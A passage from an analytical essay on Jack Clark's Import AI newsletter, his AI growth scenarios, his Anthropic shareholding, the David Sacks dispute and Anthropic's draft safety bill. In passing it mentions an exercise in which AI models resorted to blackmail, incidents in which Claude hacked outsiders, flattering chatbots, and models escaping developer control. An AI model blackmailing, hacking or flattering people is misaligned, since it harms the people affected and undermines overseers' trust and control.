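Clark's economic forecasts seem to have changed in the same way. In an interview recorded in March 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), he expected AI to bring economic growth of 3 to 5 per cent a year, while some enthusiasts predicted 20 to 30 per cent. He thought the physical world would slow things down, and saw a high chance of a political movement to protect human jobs. In Bangkok he said that American output, now a little over $30 trillion, could reach $44 trillion by 2030, which is growth of about 10 per cent a year over four years.

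But the second figure is a scenario, not a forecast. Clark said it would follow "if you assume" that AI systems can do a broad range of tasks on their own and that businesses adopt them quickly. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the modelling by Anthropic's economists, calls it the most extreme of three scenarios. The amounts are adjusted for inflation to 2025 prices. The last column below is calculated from the baseline's growth rate of about 2 per cent.

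| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Compared with baseline | Average growth a year, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no extra effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | – | 2% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 9.4% |

Clark's forecast from 2025 matches the middle scenario. Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent a year around 2030, still below the 20 to 30 per cent he had rejected. He certainly chose to present a different number. He may also have changed his mind about growth, but the speech doesn't show that, because he gave no probability for any scenario.

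That choice matters because Clark attached the $44 trillion to "singularity-esque conditions" in a speech announcing that the singularity had begun, so listeners could easily hear a prediction. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported the condition and compared the figure with a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five respondents thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. Clark knows that the boom is hard to find in national statistics. In *Import AI 459* (June 2026), he covered a paper that estimates the American AI economy is growing by about 2,000 per cent a year and tries to explain why so little of that growth appears in GDP.

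### Why the tone changed

The simplest explanation is that AI got much better. Clark said in Bangkok that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, had risen from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent. On a test of unpublished physics problems, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right after the experts found errors in some of their own answers. Clark also becomes more cautious when results are poor, which suggests that he responds to evidence. In issue 467 he reported that an AI agent had attempted the research behind two unpublished papers, and that the researchers who wrote those papers had rejected both attempts. He wrote that the singularity "could be delayed".

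Better models explain only part of the change in Clark's tone. Models were far stronger in 2024 than in 2019, yet his willingness to support drastic policies in 2024 fell short of his confidence about risk in 2019.

Clark's job changes explain less of the shift in tone than they first appear to. If joining Anthropic had caused it, it should have shown in 2021, but the clearest break came four years later. He also gave the Berkeley speech five months before he took charge of the Anthropic Institute. The best evidence that his job mattered is his promise to be "more forthright", which he made on behalf of both himself and the company. This suggests that the new tone was partly a joint decision about communication. His position also brings him larger audiences, since the IMF is unlikely to have invited him only for writing a hobby newsletter.

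Much of the rest of the change in tone comes from the format. Nearly all the dramatic passages are in essays and speeches, where Clark talks about himself, while his ordinary summaries are still fairly calm. In issue 482, for instance, he reports on a new set of drone images with possible military uses and says that armies probably have little need of it. But the summaries have changed somewhat too. In issue 481 he presents a small startup's automated biology laboratory under "Symptoms of the singularity", a heading that would have looked odd beside the Baidu item of 2021.

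The improvement in models is the most convincing reason for Clark's shorter timelines. His decision to speak out and his move to speeches better explain why he sounds so different, because he and Amodei had already drawn the basic lesson from the boat in 2016.

### Slowing down

Clark's view of a slowdown has changed in substance as well as tone. In 2023 he wondered whether the wish for orderly progress was just a matter of political taste, and in 2024 he opposed a worldwide halt. At Oxford in 2026, he said that if people could "elegantly slow" AI development to gain time, it "would likely be a good thing". In Bangkok he called for ways "to pace or otherwise control its development". Such control is milder than a halt, but enforcing it would require the kind of lasting power that worried him in 2024, and he did not mention that worry again in Bangkok.

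Clark doubts that any company can slow down alone. In issue 467 he calls slowing down a "giant collective action problem", and he told NPR much the same in September. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but any that does so alone loses ground, so they all keep going. His comment in issue 467 was about *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by roughly 1,337 employees of AI companies that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei signed it, as did senior figures at OpenAI and Google. A slowdown would also require a way to check who is training what, and in 2023 Clark asked whether that would still be possible once developers could train large models on scattered computers.

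The obvious objection is that Anthropic is also in the race. In the same Oxford lecture, Clark said the company was "aggressively using Claude" and felt more like 40,000 people than 4,000. He said one of its largest tasks was working out how staff could get out of the way of AI systems, because people often slowed them down. When he spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which would add investors who expect it to grow.

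Clark can fairly reply that the other developers would carry on if Anthropic stopped. But every developer can say the same, so this reply would excuse them all equally. Signing the statement is some evidence of good faith, but it required little of Anthropic, because the statement is a call for the means to slow down and commits nobody to using them. Clark said in Bangkok that companies like Anthropic will have to decide how much oversight to apply when AI does AI research. Anthropic could choose closer human supervision of that work now, without a treaty, though it would lose some speed.

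## The debate over a company founder writing the newsletter

Clark owns about $23 billion of Anthropic shares, so he would probably lose money from the slowdown he says might be good for the world. Critics often combine three charges against him or the company, though each requires a different kind of evidence.

The mildest charge is a conflict of interest, which means that writers stand to gain or lose from their own reporting, whether or not they slant it. Share ownership records are enough to prove it. To show that the writing itself is biased, a critic would need similar cases in which Clark treats Anthropic more gently than its rivals, or important bad news about Claude that he left out. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape public rules to serve themselves. The evidence for it would be in draft laws and lobbying, and a company could capture its regulator even if one of its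 founders wrote a fair newsletter.

### Clark's stake in Anthropic

Fortune (2026) reported that Forbes estimated Clark's wealth at $3.7 billion in January 2026, the same as for each of Anthropic's six other listed co-founders. In September, according to 凤凰网, Forbes included him in its list of the 400 richest Americans with $15.5 billion. These estimates were rough while Anthropic was private. NDTV's *Anthropic co-founders worth $8 billion as company becomes most valuable AI startup* gives Bloomberg's figure from May, which is about half of Forbes's September estimate.

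Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest listing ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The research company FutureSearch (2026), citing the final prospectus, put Clark's holding at 238.9 million shares, which were worth $23.2 billion at the end of the first day. He had sold another 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million before tax. The share price rose from $83 to $97.17 on the first day, which added about $3.4 billion to the value of the shares he kept.

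The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and they cannot sell any more for 365 days. If Clark gave away 80 per cent at the November price, he would still have about $4.6 billion. The pledge reduces his personal gain, but the causes he supports would also receive more if the price rose.

It is less clear what kind of coverage would make Clark richer. News of fast progress suggests that Anthropic's products will be valuable. Warnings of disaster may frighten customers and bring in regulation, or they may advertise how powerful the products are. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, expresses sympathy for cynics who see such warnings as advertising. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic called too dangerous for public release. Two months later, Anthropic released a version with guardrails. But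 the guardrails may have made the release acceptable, and the essay is about Anthropic's announcements, not Clark's writing.

### What Clark tells readers

In the preface to issue 477, dated 19 October 2026, Clark describes himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, an agent behind it, and a translator between communities. He writes that he is trying "to be truthful and to be clear about my own culpability", and calls this a permanent work in progress.

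Few executives would use a word as strong as "culpability" about their own products, but the preface doesn't mention Clark's shares or the listing, which was then a month away. In the speech below it, Clark says that he co-founded Anthropic and that its researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He was speaking to bankers and policymakers, who had no way to check that figure and might well take it as a sign of the company's prospects. They knew where he worked, but knowing the size of his stake would have helped them judge the claim.

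Clark's disclosures seem to depend on the occasion. He wrote the preface to accompany a major speech, and in issue 455, the essay on automated AI research, he thanks Anthropic colleagues for their comments. The greeting at the top of issue 477 does not mention his employer. Many newsrooms forbid reporters to own shares in companies they cover. Clark could hardly follow that rule, but he could regularly disclose his job and shareholding in a single sentence.

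One defence of the arrangement is that a founder has inside knowledge as well as a conflict of interest. In The Ringer's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson says he invited Clark on to his podcast to ask questions that only someone in Clark's position could answer. One was what right a private business has to build something for profit if its executives think it may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to interview an insider, but it applies less well to Import AI, where Clark mostly summarizes papers that anyone can read.

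### The dispute with David Sacks

In October 2025 Clark shared the text of his Berkeley speech on the social network X. On 14 October Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, quoted the post and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

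Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how others soon took sides. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Sacks replied that Hoffman was a leading funder of "dirty tricks" against President Trump. Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. On 21 October Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims and stressing how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance.

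Several of these people also had a financial stake in AI. Hoffman said that his firm had invested in Anthropic, and Musk ran a competing AI company. Dismissing arguments because of a financial stake would exclude most of the participants.

Sacks made two claims, that Anthropic exaggerates the danger and that it does so to obtain rules that suit it. Clark's history counts against the first claim. In 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, he and Amodei were writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, so he is unlikely to have invented the worry for the company's benefit. Anthropic may still choose its examples for effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team on an exercise in which AI models resorted to blackmail. This person said the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk vivid. That isn't dishonest if the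 company describes the experiment accurately, but readers should know that Anthropic may design a test partly to persuade them.

The evidence on the second claim is mixed. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, California's transparency law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei later wrote that the company "played a key role" in that law and others. So Sacks was right that Anthropic had influence. But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which does not fit well with an aim of crushing them. It also wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. The law therefore demanded fairly little change from Anthropic or its biggest rivals.

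Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. By then the argument was about how to license or regulate AI and had little to do with Clark's essay.

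### Critics of Clark and critics of Anthropic

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, gives the clearest verdict on the newsletter itself. He wrote that he tends to ignore predictions with so much hype, especially from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of his "excellent long-running newsletter".

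Several hundred issues give readers many chances to find a writer's errors, so Clark's long record is a sensible reason to trust his summaries. It is a weaker reason to trust his forecasts, because someone can describe research accurately and still predict badly. Willison was discussing Clark's prediction that AI systems would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. That prediction has held up better than Willison might have expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Clark on mathematics, but his forecast also covered controlling drones and robots.

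Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He based this on his experience of listening to companies, and it fits the long history of Clark's worries. But sincere people can still be biased, because a large stake in a company can lead them to believe what suits it. Albergotti also cites the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

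Most other critics write about Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, argues that the company clings to its safety mission while building ever more powerful agents. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. These complaints are serious, and Clark shares responsibility for the company's conduct as a co-founder, but they are not evidence that he misreports research.

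In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as everyday chatbot errors. The same complaint could apply to the newsletter, because a writer could overemphasize future risks through the choice of topics even if every sentence were true. Clark covers some present harms, including the study of flattering chatbots in issue 431, but his speeches give far more space to what AI may do later.

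### Looking for bias

Clark's joke, in which Ford calmly admits that its cars might run over crowds, was aimed at a safety paper that Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals, published in April 2025. Willison took the joke from Clark's item on that paper.

Clark has since had an opportunity to make the same joke about Anthropic. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, which Mowshowitz includes in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. A fair test of bias would compare how sharply Clark treated the letter and the DeepMind paper, but no critic in this dispute has pointed to anything he wrote about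 the letter.

The nearest counterpart to the Ford joke is probably the Berkeley speech, where Clark compared Claude to a talking hammer. The comparison made his own company's product sound alarming, but only the product is strange in it, whereas in the Ford joke he mocks the company for talking so calmly. He did tell the Berkeley audience to "force us" to publish more, which at least counts Anthropic among the companies that need pressure.

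The charge of bias therefore remains unproven. One joke about a rival could reflect favouritism, but a writer who likes mockery would joke this way about any company. Clark's description of two competitors' models as "worse-than-Chinese" in issue 476 raises the same suspicion, although the published scores largely supported him.

Issue 455 is a better test because Anthropic had much more at stake. Clark published his forecast that AI would soon do its own research in May 2026, the same month investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft share-sale documents to the US regulator. The forecast was useful publicity for a company preparing to sell shares whose value depended on AI progress.

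Clark based the forecast mainly on public results, and outsiders run several of the benchmarks he used, so readers can check most of the case without trusting him. Anthropic's speed test is an exception, because the company published it and chose what to measure. The colleagues he thanks may have caught errors, but they work for the same company and could easily share his assumptions. Because he thanks them publicly, readers can at least take that into account.

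The later evidence does not suggest that Clark was exaggerating. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. If Anthropic had been inflating its progress to attract investors, the report would probably have overstated the acceleration. METR's finding is better evidence about the report than about Clark's forecast, which will remain open until the end of 2028. The finding also does not show what Clark chose to leave out of the newsletter. As an executive of a listed company, he now has legal as well as commercial reasons to leave out unpublished results.

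### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the bill came from the company and said it set out proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies, and the companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

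Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress, and finds it much weaker. His main objections are these:

- Evaluators would need no licence and would have no standards to meet, so they could compete to offer the least demanding inspection.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would have to weigh the harm that a ban would do to the developer.
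- States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, while the Commerce Department could never write stricter standards of its own.

Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model in use.

This supports a charge of regulatory capture better than anything in the dispute with Sacks. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking too much regulation, whereas Hashim thinks it sought too little and put its business first. Hashim partly accepts a more charitable explanation, which is that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic, so the company had reason to fear officials with wide powers. That fear could justify review by a court, but it doesn't explain the lack of standards for evaluators, since Congress could write those into the law itself.

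The draft also has provisions that a company trying only to escape regulation would probably have left out. Hashim considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, systems that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stanciuc (2026) also reports this in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Congress has not passed the bill, so it is at most evidence of an attempt at regulatory capture.

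The draft bill fits some of what Clark has written and conflicts with the rest. In 2024 he warned that governments rarely return the powers they receive, and a bill that makes intervention difficult fits that warning. But in 2021 he and Whittlestone warned against leaving measurement to companies, and letting companies choose and pay their evaluators comes close to doing so. The bill is also hard to reconcile with his timetable. Hashim points out that Clark expects recursive self-improvement possibly in 2027, while the bill would let only Congress tighten the rules. The day after Politico published the draft, Clark called for "unusual and serious rules" in Bangkok.

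No public evidence shows that Clark wrote or approved the draft. Sarah Heck now leads the Public Policy team, and Cimino spoke for the company about the bill. As a co-founder, Clark may have had a say, but he doesn't mention it in his preface of 19 October.

Critics have tied him more directly to an earlier argument over New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, accuses him of falsely claiming that the bill would harm small companies. If the accusation is right, he misdescribed a safety law in a way that suited his employer. The accusation concerns his policy work, not his research summaries. It is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Anthropic was imposing state regulation on small companies, because here Clark was defending them against it.
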